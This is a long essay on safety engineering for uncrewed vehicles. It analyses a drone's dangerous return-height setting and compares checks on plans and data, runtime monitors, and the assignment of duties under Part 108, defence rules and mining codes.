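Thomas has the analyst examine class 1 in more detail by going through the controller's responsibilities, way of deciding, beliefs, interpretation of information, current state and other inputs. The contractor's checklist may make the planner responsible for the route but not mention the return. Or the planner may have a drawing that correctly gives the mast's height as 40 metres, which seems to be all the information needed. Class 1 covers only causes within the controller, so if the planner never received the height of the ridge, the reasons for that belong in class 2.

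The question from the Mars example works well on class 2. How can planning software with no fault show a reassuring "60 m" when the drone would hit the mast? It only repeats the stored number, so the display would look the same if the mast were 200 metres tall.

The software could calculate the smallest clearance on the return path and show it to the planner. This would deal with classes 1 and 2, whatever the planner believed about the 60 metres. It wouldn't deal with classes 3 and 4 if the software used the planned settings, because the drone's actual settings may differ. The software should therefore read the values back from the drone, repeat the calculation after the last upload and include every setting that can change the drone's height. For example, with the 70-metre limit in place, the drone would clear the mast by less than 5 metres even with a return height of 85 metres.

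Class 4 also explains the need for the 20-metre margin. ArduPilot warns that a returning drone measures its height mainly by air pressure, so it will climb or descend as the weather changes the pressure. Near sea level, pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of height. If the weather lowers the pressure by 1 hectopascal after launch, the drone flies about 8 metres lower than its reading, and a planned clearance of 20 metres becomes about 12.

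The configurer could instead draw an exclusion zone around the mast. PX4 version 1.20 can plan a return path around such zones, but not over them. The geofence allowance is 100 units by default and each circle uses 8, so twelve circles fit but a thirteenth exceeds the limit. The drone then ignores all thirteen when choosing its return path and flies directly home. A configurer who adds the mast as the thirteenth zone would get a warning at upload, but might not realise that the other twelve no longer affect the return path either.

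Zones can also cut the drone off from home, for example where several overlap. PX4 recalculates the return path throughout the flight but does not report that no path exists until a return begins. It sends this report to the ground station, which cannot receive it if the link has been lost.

Thomas's classes also apply to the goal-setter, although the drone doesn't store the deadline. For example, a manager might keep a weekly deadline after the site has grown to five tanks.

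- In class 1 the manager knows that the work has grown, but the company judges managers by the number of finished inspections.
- In class 2 the manager sees only photographs and a count. Both look fine because the crew has started flying in stronger winds to keep up.
- In class 3 the manager relaxes the deadline and tells the operator, while the contractor's scheduling software keeps the old date.
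- In class 4 everyone hears about the new deadline, but the crew has another job booked on Friday afternoon and hurries anyway.

The class 2 scenario seems the most worrying, because the feedback looks better the more risk the crew takes. The manager needs to know how many flights went ahead close to the wind limit, which more photographs would not show.

Thomas says that in every application so far, the formal approach has revealed critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, including flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because he developed the approach and nine of the 14 applications he lists are MIT theses or talks at an MIT workshop. He acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to teach and that it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer. The water company probably benefited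 most from classes 3 and 4, because someone who had just discovered the planner's misreading could easily have corrected the return height and stopped there.

### Requirements for each role

STPA turns each unsafe control action into a constraint by reversing it. For example, the planner must not store a direct return when the mast is taller than the return height allows. This constraint is correct but of little help to a planner who thinks the drone will clear the mast by 20 metres. The loss scenarios show what each person would need to comply.

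| Role | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Goal-setter | Rank the deadline, the photographs and the safety limits. Name someone who may postpone a flight. Review the deadline whenever the site changes. |
| Mission planner | State the unit and reference point of every height. Check the return path as well as the route. Recheck both after any change. |
| Configurer | Record the reason for each limit, the sites it suits and an expiry date. Tell planners about every change. |
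| Operator | Before launch, read what the drone will do if the link fails, and refuse to fly if the clearance is too small. |
| Operating company | Send planners and configurers a record of every automatic return. |

The first requirement for the planner covers units and the *datum*, the point or surface from which a height is measured. According to ArduPilot's *Copter-4.7.0 released!*, version 4.7 of its multicopter software replaced the return height setting RTL_ALT, in centimetres, with RTL_ALT_M, in metres. Someone who typed 60 into the old setting was asking for 60 centimetres. Since the return height is only a minimum, the drone in this case would have come home at its current 30 metres, crossing the ridge 5 metres above the ground. The new name would prevent that mistake but not the planner's mistake about the datum, which is held in a separate setting. Parrot's documentation for programmers,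 *RTH feature*, does include the datum, giving the altitude of a custom return location as "above takeoff".

Rechecking after *any* change has to include software updates. ArduPilot normally converts old settings automatically, but its *Parameter Name Changes* warns about a setting that used to list the safety checks to run before takeoff and now lists the checks to skip. Version 4.7 also rescaled, without renaming, a setting for how quickly the drone responds to the sticks, and anyone who had customised it has to reduce the value by a third. Comparing the settings before and after the update would not reveal the rescaling, because the number stays the same while its effect changes.

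UgCS can save a hash of the route on the vehicle. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. This would help the operator confirm that the drone has the route the planner checked. To catch the scenarios above, the company would need a hash that also covered the return height, the height limit, the geofence and the software version.

ArduPilot's *Serious terrain data error and how to fix your vehicle* describes a partial precedent for expiry dates. Some of the ground heights in ArduPilot's downloadable terrain files had been wrong since 2022. In part of New Zealand, land about 200 metres high appeared as sea, and an aircraft following the terrain crashed. Version 4.7 prevents a vehicle from arming, meaning that its motors can't start, if its preflight check loads one of the old files. If the vehicle loads one in flight, the operator only gets a warning.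 An expired setting should likewise prevent arming but only trigger a warning in flight, because a drone that dropped its return height in mid-air would be less safe than one that kept an old value. The crash is also a reason not to have the water company's drone measure its return height from the terrain. Doing so would make the planner's reading correct, but the clearance would then depend on a stored map.

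However, ArduPilot's check responds to a known fault, whereas an ordinary expiry date is a guess about how long a site will stay the same. A phone company could put up a taller mast the day after a survey. A short expiry period catches this sooner but creates more renewals, which people may approve without checking. It would probably be better to set a long period and require the operator, who visits every week, to report new structures.

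Without the record of automatic returns, a near miss can go unnoticed. If the drone passes the mast with two metres to spare while the link is down, it lands normally and the operator has nothing to report. Software could compare the path in the flight log with the known obstacles and send the planner the smallest clearance. The configurer should get the same figure and a list of the sites that use each setting.

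The operator's display should state the consequences of the stored settings in a sentence or two. For this flight it might read: "If the link fails, the drone will climb to 60 m above launch and fly straight home. It will pass 5 m below the top of the mast." An operator who read that would not launch. The message has to appear before takeoff, because afterwards the operator may have no link to the drone and be unable to act on it. It also has to be short. A page listing forty stored assumptions would technically meet the requirement, but operators would probably stop reading it after a few weeks.

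Finally, the company has to change the settings and repeat the analysis for each change. A return height of 85 metres gives the 20 metres of clearance that the planner wanted, but only if the configurer also raises the 70-metre height limit. Someone may have chosen that limit to keep the drone below low-flying aircraft, or just because it was a round number. If nobody recorded the reason, the configurer can't tell whether raising the limit to clear the mast would put the drone in the path of a helicopter.

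## The case for checking plans and settings instead of modelling people

An unmanned vehicle receives its settings without the reasons behind them. The water company's drone receives the numbers 60 and 70 and a list of waypoints, and it flies the same path whether an expert or a tired beginner typed them. An engineer could therefore argue for examining the plan, map or settings file. Engineers can specify what a file must contain, test it and reject it without knowing who wrote it.

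The worked analysis needed several scenarios to explain why a planner might store a dangerous return path. A program that calculates a clearance of −5 metres over the mast can reject the plan without anyone having to predict how a person might go wrong. The program also applies the same check to the two-hundredth plan as to the first, and it can run again after every upload.

### Three questions about a file

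A check compares a file with something else, and the choice of comparison determines what the check can establish.

| Question | Compare the file with | Return height of 60 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | The software's rules on format, range and allowed combinations | Passes, because the autopilot accepts 60 |
| Is it safe in this environment? | The ground, obstacles, weather and behaviour of the vehicle | Fails, because the drone would pass 5 metres below the top of the mast |
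| Is it what the person wanted? | The intentions of the goal-setter and planner | Fails, because the planner wanted 20 metres of clearance |

Checks of form are useful. In Orlando, checking that every drone held its launch file would probably have stopped the show before take-off. But a well-formed file can easily be dangerous. As with the Ariane angle, a fixed range check could not reject 60 metres, because that value suits most of the water company's sites.

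A plan can be safe and still be wrong. A route that photographs a neighbour's tank from a sensible distance would pass every clearance and battery check, but the inspection would fail. Conversely, a plan can be unsafe even though it does what the manager wants, such as taking close-up photographs while people are working on the tank.

### Settings files in certified aircraft

Makers of certified aircraft have detailed rules for settings files. Under DO-178C, their main software standard, such a file is called a *parameter data item file*, and engineers must verify it separately from the program that reads it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group for the standard, explains in a short paper how the two objectives involved differ.

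One objective is that the file be correct and complete. It must have the structure that the software's high-level requirements define, with nothing extra, and each value must be correct and consistent with the others. The other objective is to show that verification covered every element. Engineers could do this with a table that links each element to the test that examined it and the result. The coverage objective applies at the standard's three most demanding software levels, and at the top two it requires independent verification.

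Often nobody knows the values when regulators certify the software. In an example from the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), the factory gives each engine control its own table of corrections for its pressure sensor. A bad reading from that sensor could stop the engine. Thousands of tables are possible, so the certified requirements fix only the table's size and the permitted ranges, and the factory checks the numbers in each table when it tests the finished unit.

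The forum also describes a flight control system that checks whether its stored adjustment values are within range. The forum warns that a wrong value inside the range could still affect safety. One aircraft manufacturer therefore writes a specification for each file. Staff compare it by hand with the aircraft the customer ordered and with the rules on values that must not occur together, then try the file in system tests. The comparison with the order is a limited check that the settings match what the customer wanted.

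Tools need checking as well. If a tool fills in the file and nobody verifies the result, engineers must qualify that tool under a stricter criterion than they would use for a tool that only checks the file. The Global Hawk's planning software, which produced the unvalidated taxi speed, would have come under the stricter criterion.

All this depends on the requirements being right. An FAA study found that the safety argument implicit in DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. The wrong angle in the Ariane specification would have passed these checks. A small drone flying under Part 107 needs no airworthiness certificate, so its operating company may never encounter these rules.

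### Maps and the aeronautical data chain

Maps of terrain and obstacles come under a different standard, DO-200B, and the FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) explains how to apply it. Aeronautical data typically passes from a government to a data provider, then to the maker of the aircraft's electronics, and then to the airline. At each handover, the two parties agree on requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format.

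The databases are too large for anyone to approve every value, so the FAA examines the supplier's process instead and issues a letter of acceptance. The amount of checking depends on how much harm an error could do. Suppliers must audit themselves at least once a year and report confirmed errors that could affect safety within 72 hours. ArduPilot's terrain files had contained errors since 2022, and a similar duty to look for and report errors might have shortened that period.

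A company that receives data from an accepted supplier does not have to validate it again, although the FAA recommends further checks where possible. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but an error that one company misses may then be passed on through several others. The end user remains responsible for ensuring that the data suits its intended use.

The rules are least developed for data that an operating company makes for itself. The FAA calls this *tailored data* and noted in 2016 that no requirements had been established for it. A supplier may pass such data only to the company that asked for it. An exclusion zone that a configurer draws around a phone mast is much the same kind of data. RTCA, which publishes the standard, has since approved a newer edition, DO-200C, according to its *Insights from June Special Committee Meetings on Aviation Standards!* (2024).

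### Looking for hazards in the data

Both standards assume that somebody has already worked out which errors matter. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) gives a method for finding them. The club, a professional network, wants engineers to treat data as carefully as hardware and software in a safety analysis. Analysts list the important pieces of data and ask what would happen if each one lost a property that safety depends on. The guidance names 24 such properties, and four of them apply well to the water company's drone.

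| Property | Meaning | How the drone's data could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The data follows a common view of the world, including units | The drone measures 60 metres from launch, while the planner reads it as height above ground |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | The obstacle map lacks the mast |
| Timeliness | The data is as up to date as it needs to be | The phone company has put up a taller mast |
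| History | The data has a record of changes | Nobody noted why someone chose the 70-metre height limit |

This approach succeeds in the first row, because analysts could find the planner's misreading by examining the number, without modelling the planner. They would be less likely to discover that the planner and the configurer have no contact. The Safety-Critical Systems Club said in the 2025 edition of its guidance that the document did not consider staff competence or organisational structure. The club presents the guidance as a supplement to existing standards, so it isn't claiming that checks on data make other analysis unnecessary.

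The 2025 edition also sets a level of rigour, from 0 to 4, for checking each piece of data. The level depends on how severe an accident would be and roughly how likely it is. To judge likelihood, analysts consider how directly an error leads to an accident, how much the system relies on the data, and how easily people or equipment could prevent, detect or correct the error. They use the *lowest* likelihood that any of these considerations supports.

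Suppose a falling drone could kill one person, which the club classes as "major". Suppose also that analysts rate the likelihood as high because a return from the tank would hit the mast, the drone relies completely on the stored return height, nobody else checks that height, and nobody can correct it without a radio link. The return height then gets level 4. If the company installs an easy guard, such as software that blocks a launch when the clearance is too small, the likelihood becomes low and the grade falls to level 2.

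The club acknowledges that using the lowest rating may seem odd, and it requires a guard to be in place before it counts. Even so, one guard outweighs every other consideration, which seems generous when the guard may have gaps.

Rejecting bad data can also cause trouble. In a 2020 hazard study, the team considered how a system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. For example, if a drone rejects each new version of a geofence because of a formatting error, it may keep flying with last year's.

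### Simulation and proof

A mission plan needs a different check from a single setting, because its effect depends on what happens during the flight. Engineers can simulate the flight and introduce an emergency. For a route with 40 waypoints and three possible emergencies (a lost link, a low battery and lost satellite positioning), trying each emergency at each waypoint takes 120 runs. Trying every pair of different emergencies takes 3 × 40 × 40 = 4,800 runs. A computer can manage this, but the number grows quickly with each further emergency.

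Whether a simulation exposes a bad plan depends on which runs are chosen. The plan passes if the simulated link fails when the water company's drone is 100 metres out, because the drone flies home without going near the mast. If the link fails at the tank, the drone hits the mast.

A formal check uses logic to cover all the cases in a mathematical model at once. Let *c* be the drone's height when the link fails, *r* the return height and *L* the height limit, all measured from launch. Then:

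height at the mast = min(*L*, max(*c*, *r*))

The top of the mast is 65 metres above launch, so clearing it by 20 metres requires a height of at least 85 metres. A program called a *solver* searches for values that break this rule. If there is no height limit and *r* = 60, it soon finds one, such as *c* = 30, which gives a height of 60 metres. If *r* is raised to 85, still with no limit, it can prove that no such value exists, whatever the drone's height when the link fails.

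But the real drone has a height limit of 70 metres, which leaves a clearance of 5 metres at most. The proof is mathematically correct, but the plan is unsafe because whoever built the model left out *L*. They also assumed that the drone measures its height correctly, that the mast is 40 metres tall and that the drone flies home in a straight line. Simulation has the same weakness, as the parameters missing from the Ariane simulation showed.

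### A safety case for each configuration

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Writing one by hand for every drone flight would be impractical, so *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating them. Its method, SafeSPLE, is meant for a future traffic system that would decide whether a small drone may enter controlled airspace.

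The researchers start with a *feature model*, a diagram of the choices that make up a flight and the rules for combining them. Part of their model has 51 features, covering, for example, the pilot, vehicle, airspace and weather, and allows 288,202 combinations. Because the rules can be written as logic, a solver could check whether a combination is allowed. The researchers then write one general safety case with blanks for values such as the highest wind the drone can withstand, and fill them in for each flight.

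They work through two flights:

| | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DEERC D20 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $1,000 | $50 |
| Planned flight and battery life | 16 of 34 minutes | 5 of about 10 minutes |
| Gusts | 6 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Wind limit | 10 m/s | 3 m/s (assumed) |
| Result | Passes | Fails on wind |

The D20's manual says not to fly in wind but gives no speed limit, so the researchers chose 3 m/s and noted that other values might be justified. This is a cautious way to handle missing information, and it also gives whoever picks the default some control over who may fly.

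The D20's flight was one of the allowed combinations but was still unsafe, so a well-formed configuration is not necessarily a safe one. The generated safety case could have the same problem. Its worked examples cover only the pilot, the weather and the battery, so the water company's drone could pass on a calm day even if its return height were below the top of the mast. The general method could include return paths, but somebody would have to add them.

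In the pilot's part of the safety case, Hunter and colleagues expect the traffic system to admit a certified pilot with enough experience and leave the detailed checks to that pilot. The weather case is for pilots who cannot show that they meet these requirements. So even this proposal for automatic checking relies on a person for many flights. Hunter and colleagues were still building a tool to automate the process, and two examples are too few to show how often it would give the wrong answer.

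### Limits enforced during the run

Checks before take-off cannot cover a crane that arrives afterwards or a command that the software generates in flight. Engineers can add an onboard monitor that checks each command just before the vehicle carries it out. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes such a monitor for an aircraft flown in formation by a neural network, a program that learned by trial and error in simulation. The monitor is meant to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence.

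If the network's command is safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the monitor replaces it with the closest safe command, which is the *u* that minimises ‖*u*<sub>desired</sub> − *u*‖² while satisfying every safety constraint, where *u*<sub>desired</sub> is the network's command. Other designs switch to a prepared manoeuvre, and some continue it until the vehicle meets a set condition.

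The difficult part is defining "safe". A drone 20 metres inside its fence has broken no rule, but if it is flying towards the fence too fast to stop, it soon will. The *safe set* therefore includes only states from which the vehicle can still obey every limit in future. For a drone at distance *d* from the fence, approaching at speed *v* and able to brake at rate *a*, the margin is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

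and the drone is in the safe set when *h* is zero or more. At 10 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop.

The monitor also limits how quickly *h* may shrink. Far from the fence it may shrink freely, but at *h* = 0 it must not shrink at all. One simple rule requires the rate of change of *h*, plus *kh*, to be at least zero, where the designer chooses *k*. With *k* = 0.5 per second, the invented drone gets these limits at 10 m/s:

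| Distance to fence | Margin *h* | Strongest acceleration allowed towards the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | None, so it may only hold its speed or slow down |
| 35 m | 10 m | None, and it must brake at 1 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | None, and it must brake at the full 2 m/s² |

This improves on PX4's ordinary geofence, which responds only after the vehicle has crossed the line. It also works regardless of who wrote the route. But somebody still has to enter the braking rate and the position of the fence. If a heavy camera halves the braking rate to 1 m/s², the drone needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor still set to the old rate would act too late. A monitor would also enforce a fence drawn in the wrong place.

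Hobbs and colleagues planned for a hypothetical flight test, so they have no flight results. Their design keeps a safety pilot on board and adds a second monitor that can switch off the experimental controls. They used STPA to work out what the whole system needed, so their project combined an analysis of controllers with automatic limits.

### Adding the branch that a check missed

Defenders of automatic checks can reasonably reply that each of these omissions has to be fixed only once. After someone discovers that the height limit matters, an engineer can add it to the check, which then covers every later plan. Each new planner has to be trained, and trained people still overlook things. If planners who know about the problem notice it 19 times out of 20, they would let through about ten of 200 plans with that fault, while a working check would let through none. Similarly, ArduPilot won't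 arm with an old terrain file, so nobody has to remember which files were wrong.

This seems right for any fault that engineers can state as a rule, and a company should probably automate such a rule before adding another hour of training. But "once and for all" is a little optimistic. When ArduPilot rescaled a setting without renaming it, any check written for the old scale would have started accepting wrong values. A mistake in a check also affects all 200 plans in the same way, whereas two planners may make different mistakes and notice each other's.

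Someone also has to find the missing branch, preferably before an accident, and asking what people believe is one way to do it. For example, discovering that the planner misread "60 m" leads directly to a rule that every height must state what it is measured from, which software can then enforce.

Intent is the hardest of the three questions to automate. A program can compare a route with a written requirement to photograph every side of a particular tank, but not with a requirement that nobody wrote down, and goals stated in ordinary language often leave requirements out. The software can show the manager which area the photographs will cover, and the manager may notice that it is the wrong tank. Whether the manager notices depends on workload, the deadline and how clear the display is, so engineers still face the kinds of questions about people that they hoped to avoid by checking the file.

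## The case for assigning duties across the organisation

A manager's workload partly determines whether they notice that a drone is about to photograph the wrong tank, and somebody else usually sets that workload. The same is true of planners and configurers. The Global Hawk's planners were overloaded because other people had set the schedule and the budget. Neither studying the planners' beliefs more carefully nor using a program that rejected their mistakes would have given them more time.

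Some regulators therefore want the organisation to name who makes each decision, give that person the authority and skill to make it well, and control later changes to the decision. Such rules exist for commercial drones, weapons and mining trucks, but they differ considerably in how far they extend beyond the operator.

### Part 108 and its two new positions

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond anyone's sight. Congress gave it 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. According to Ryan, the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July. Some of the duties could still change, although FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transport official who expected the final rule to be very close to what the public had already seen.

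Most of the responsibility that Part 107 gives to the remote pilot in command would move to the company. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes two positions within the company. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for overall safety and security, including making sure that flights comply with the regulations and the aircraft's operating limits, and that everyone has the right training. A *flight coordinator* would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate.

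The flight coordinator does the operator's job, but with less direct control than many pilots are used to. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems. Industry groups have complained that this practically rules out flying by hand.

*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, lists further duties. Only qualified people whom the company has authorised may direct flights. The company may not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely, in emergencies as well as in normal conditions.

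How many drones one person can safely supervise depends on how well someone has written the drones' stored emergency plans. Suppose a coordinator supervises 12 drones, and a drone that returns early needs two minutes of attention, for instance to clear its landing place. One early return an hour is easy to handle. But if the mobile phone network fails, all 12 drones may start their lost-link plans together, and the coordinator would need 24 minutes to deal with them in turn. Some would be home long before then. A supervisor therefore cannot sensibly decide how many drones to assign to one person without knowing what is in the plans.

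Part 108 would make the company responsible for some planning decisions. The company would need FAA approval for the area where it flies and procedures for lost communications, and it would have to identify hazards and reduce the risk from them. Before the Nogales crash, CBP accepted a contractor's lost-link routes as proposed. A company flying under Part 108 would find that harder to do because it would be accountable for the routes itself.

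However, neither of the two positions is for a planner or a configurer. The flight records in the FAA's summary include the purpose of the flight, its path and altitudes, and the names of the operations staff assigned to it, but not who chose the return height. The summary assigns records of configuration control, meaning control over which version of each part and setting is in use, to the manufacturer. A company could probably keep every record on the list and still not be able to find out who had set the return height in its drones to 60 metres, or why.

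### US defence precepts and Directive 3000.09

The DoD has written rules about who may command an unmanned system and who may order its use. Its *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) contains short safety principles called *precepts*. Whoever controls the system should have enough information about the mission to operate it safely, and must verify that the system is in a known and intended state before starting a task. Only authorised, qualified and trained people may operate or maintain it. Designers must make the system obey only valid commands from an authorised source, and must give it a predetermined response to losing its command link.

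The precept about verifying the system's state fits the Hunter accident well, because a check when the second pilot took over might have revealed that the autopilot was off.

The precept about authorised commands is harder to apply. The officials at Nellis who destroyed a Global Hawk in 1999 sent a valid termination code and presumably had permission to test it, but they had no authority over that flight. The precept would have prevented the loss only if the designers had taken "authorised" to mean authorised for this aircraft on this day, and had built the aircraft to check for that.

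The precepts also cover the person who receives a mission plan in more detail than the person who writes it. Mission information presumably includes the plan, so the Global Hawk's crew should have known about the taxi speed of 155 knots. But a crew can have access to a plan with hundreds of waypoints and not notice one bad line.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, assigns duties further up the chain of command and is unusually direct about the people who set goals. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 edition requires people who *authorise* the use of such a weapon, *direct* its use or *operate* it to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, any treaties that apply, the weapon's safety rules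 and the rules of engagement. An officer who authorises an attack and goes off duty before the launch therefore has duties under the directive.

Under the directive, some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. If engineers change a system after its main operational test, they have to test it again to show that its critical safety features still work.

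These duties leave gaps. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not have covered either Global Hawk accident. A technician who loads a list of target descriptions does not clearly authorise, direct or operate anything. The duty of "appropriate care" applies to everyone in the chain, but it does not establish who should have caught a particular mistake. A commander might reasonably assume the operator will check the search area, while the operator assumes the commander has already done so.

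### The 2014 mine collision in Western Australia

In one mining case, the regulator blamed the way people changed a map. In 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste rock on a night shift at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. A control room operator told one truck to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop, which would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were on the mine's digital road map, but no signs or markings on the ground warned the drivers of manned vehicles.

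A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a display for monitoring the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go. When the driver realised where it was going, he or she tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not respond in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

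According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, Western Australia's safety regulator, one direct cause was that the loop was available in the control system before anyone had marked the intersection or told people what it was for. The report also found that the mine's change management was inadequate for planning roads and assigning them in the control system.

Whoever released the loop was acting as a configurer. Checking the map file might well have found nothing wrong, because the loop could have been a good road for the truck. The control room operator would also have had little reason to suspect a problem, since an unmarked intersection looks the same on a screen as a marked one. The mine needed a rule that nobody could release a road until somebody had inspected it on site.

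### What the mining code asks of map editors

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is a code of practice that the department developed with mine operators and equipment makers. A company may use another method that is at least as safe, but courts may use the code as evidence of what the company should have known and could reasonably have done. In the code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

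Most of the rules on competence use "must". Staff must be competent in their tasks, and the company must document how it assessed them. When equipment or working methods change, the company must have a system for consulting the people affected, retraining them where necessary and reassessing them. The rules are not limited to drivers, so they also cover the people who edit the map. JAXA's support company would have had trouble meeting such a standard, because Hitomi's configurer was doing the job for the first time with tools that had no manual.

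The advice to mine planners mostly uses "should". Planners should understand the technology's limits, verify survey data, keep driverless vehicles away from people where they can, and manage changes to the mine's design. The code also recommends controls on changes to the autonomous system itself. The second column below gives invented examples of how a mine could apply them to a new loop.

| Control in the code | Example for a new loop |
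|---|---|
| Approval before anyone changes the design or configuration | A named manager approves the loop after checking which manned vehicles use that road |
| Limits on who can make changes, and when | Only two map editors can release a road, and never during a shift |
| Review and acceptance testing after a change | A supervisor drives the route and confirms that the signs match the map, while the loop is still closed to trucks |
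| Communication of changes | Every driver hears about the loop before the next shift |
| A log of changes | The log shows who released the loop, when and for what purpose |
| Periodic review for unauthorised changes | An auditor compares the released roads with the approvals |

The risks listed in the code include failing to turn a "virtual intersection" into an actual one on the ground, which is almost exactly what went wrong in 2014. They also include failing to update survey plans and losing knowledge of the system when competent people leave.

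Judging by the FAA's summary, the code appears to be more specific about changes than Part 108. But it leaves each mine to decide who approves a road. It also excludes remote operations centres, although the regulator said in a 2019 statement published by Fully Loaded, a transport news site, that operators were controlling these systems from Perth as well as from the mines. The code does not cover drones either, so a drone company could borrow its ideas but would have no duty under it.

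There is little evidence of how much the code has helped. The 2019 statement followed a slow-speed collision between driverless trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two trucks that had stopped, as designed, after a communications failure. Two workers went to recover them by hand, and the trucks drove forward as the workers tried to climb aboard. The regulator again asked for training and competence assessments, and for mines to assess the risks of overriding the system.

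Nobody knows how many other incidents the code prevented, so these do not show that it failed. Driverless haul trucks have a markedly lower overall collision risk than manually driven ones, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). That comparison reflects every difference between the two kinds of truck, so it cannot isolate the effect of named duties or change control.

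### When everyone has a duty and nobody answers

Suppose the water company's drone hits the phone mast. The manager says a professional planned the flight. The planner says the return height came from the depot, the configurer says 60 metres suits nearly every site, and the operator says the drone passed its checks. All four are telling the truth, but the company had divided the work among them without assigning anyone to make sure the drone cleared the mast.

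This is the main objection to spreading duties, and it has come up in the argument over Part 108. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot. It considers the title "flight coordinator" ambiguous compared with established posts such as chief pilot, and says that aviation safety depends on clear accountability. It wants coordinators to have training comparable to that of the specialists who staff control centres for air ambulance helicopters. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that pilots' associations have also objected to the lighter training requirements for drone operators.

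The objection is partly right. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, which gives the pilot a personal reason to refuse a risky flight and a good answer to a manager who insists on flying. A coordinator without a certificate may find it harder to refuse. But a certificate would not have helped anyone see a hidden setting, so certification does less to prevent mistakes in planning and configuration.

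Part 108 would also involve more companies. Automated data service providers could keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft, and these providers may depend on vendors they don't control. TTD, a federation of transport unions, is concerned about how reliably such services would coordinate with ordinary air traffic control. If a vendor's software supplied an old map, the flight coordinator might be three contracts away from the person who could correct it.

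Defenders of shared duties can reply that airlines have divided this kind of work for decades. At a US airline, a *dispatcher* on the ground plans flights, and a rule-making document in the Federal Register describes dispatchers as jointly responsible with the pilot in command. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the dispatcher must monitor each flight, send the crew any information needed for safety, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. During the flight, the pilot commands the aircraft and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board.

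Two people share the planning, and either can stop a flight by judging it unsafe, but only one is in command during the flight. A similar division could work at the water company if it also appointed an operations supervisor.

| Decision | Accountable person | Who must supply information | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep the weekly deadline | Manager | Operator, about wind and delays | Supervisor |
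| Route and lost-link plan | Planner | Configurer, about the settings and the reasons for them | Supervisor |
| Return height and height limit | Configurer | Planner, about obstacles at each site | Supervisor |
| Whether the plan and settings are safe together | Supervisor | Planner and configurer | Operator |
| Launch | Operator | Supervisor, about any changes since the last flight | Supervisor |

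The fourth row is the one companies could most easily forget. Different people can carefully choose a return height of 85 metres and a height limit of 70 metres, and the two settings together can still leave the drone too close to the mast. If the company assigned responsibility only for the individual settings, nobody would be accountable for the resulting crash. The supervisor does not need to repeat the whole check every week, but does need to repeat it whenever anyone changes the plan or a setting.

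The comparison with airlines has a weakness, however. A dispatcher follows the flight and can send the crew new information during it. The water company's planner hears nothing about an ordinary flight and may not be working when the drone returns. A planner who is accountable for the plan has a reason to want the flight records, but someone else has to send them.

Accountability also has to come with authority. US airlines must state the duties, responsibilities and authority of their required managers in a manual, according to the federal regulations (eCFR). The FAA's guidance document *AC 120-101 CHG 1* adds that airlines must keep marketing and financial motives from adversely influencing the control of flights. If the Global Hawk programme had made one person accountable for every mission plan without letting that person postpone a flight, the main effect would have been to decide in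 advance whom to blame. For the same reason, the water company's supervisor should not report to the manager whose results depend on the number of finished inspections.

Assigning separate duties makes much less sense for a freelancer who works alone. According to Nilsson, Part 108 would exempt a certificate holder who performs every function alone from several of its safety management requirements. That seems reasonable, since having the same person sign off five times adds nothing. A change log would still be worth keeping, because in six months the freelancer may not remember why the height limit is 70 metres.

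## Hazards when software turns a person's goal into a plan

In some newer systems, a manager types "photograph every side of the storage tank by Friday, as quickly as possible", and software chooses the route and tasks. The software usually relies on a *language model*, a program that writes text or computer code in response to written instructions. Holding a planner accountable for a route assumes that a person chose it, but in these systems the manager may be the only person who decides anything about the mission before the operator sees it.

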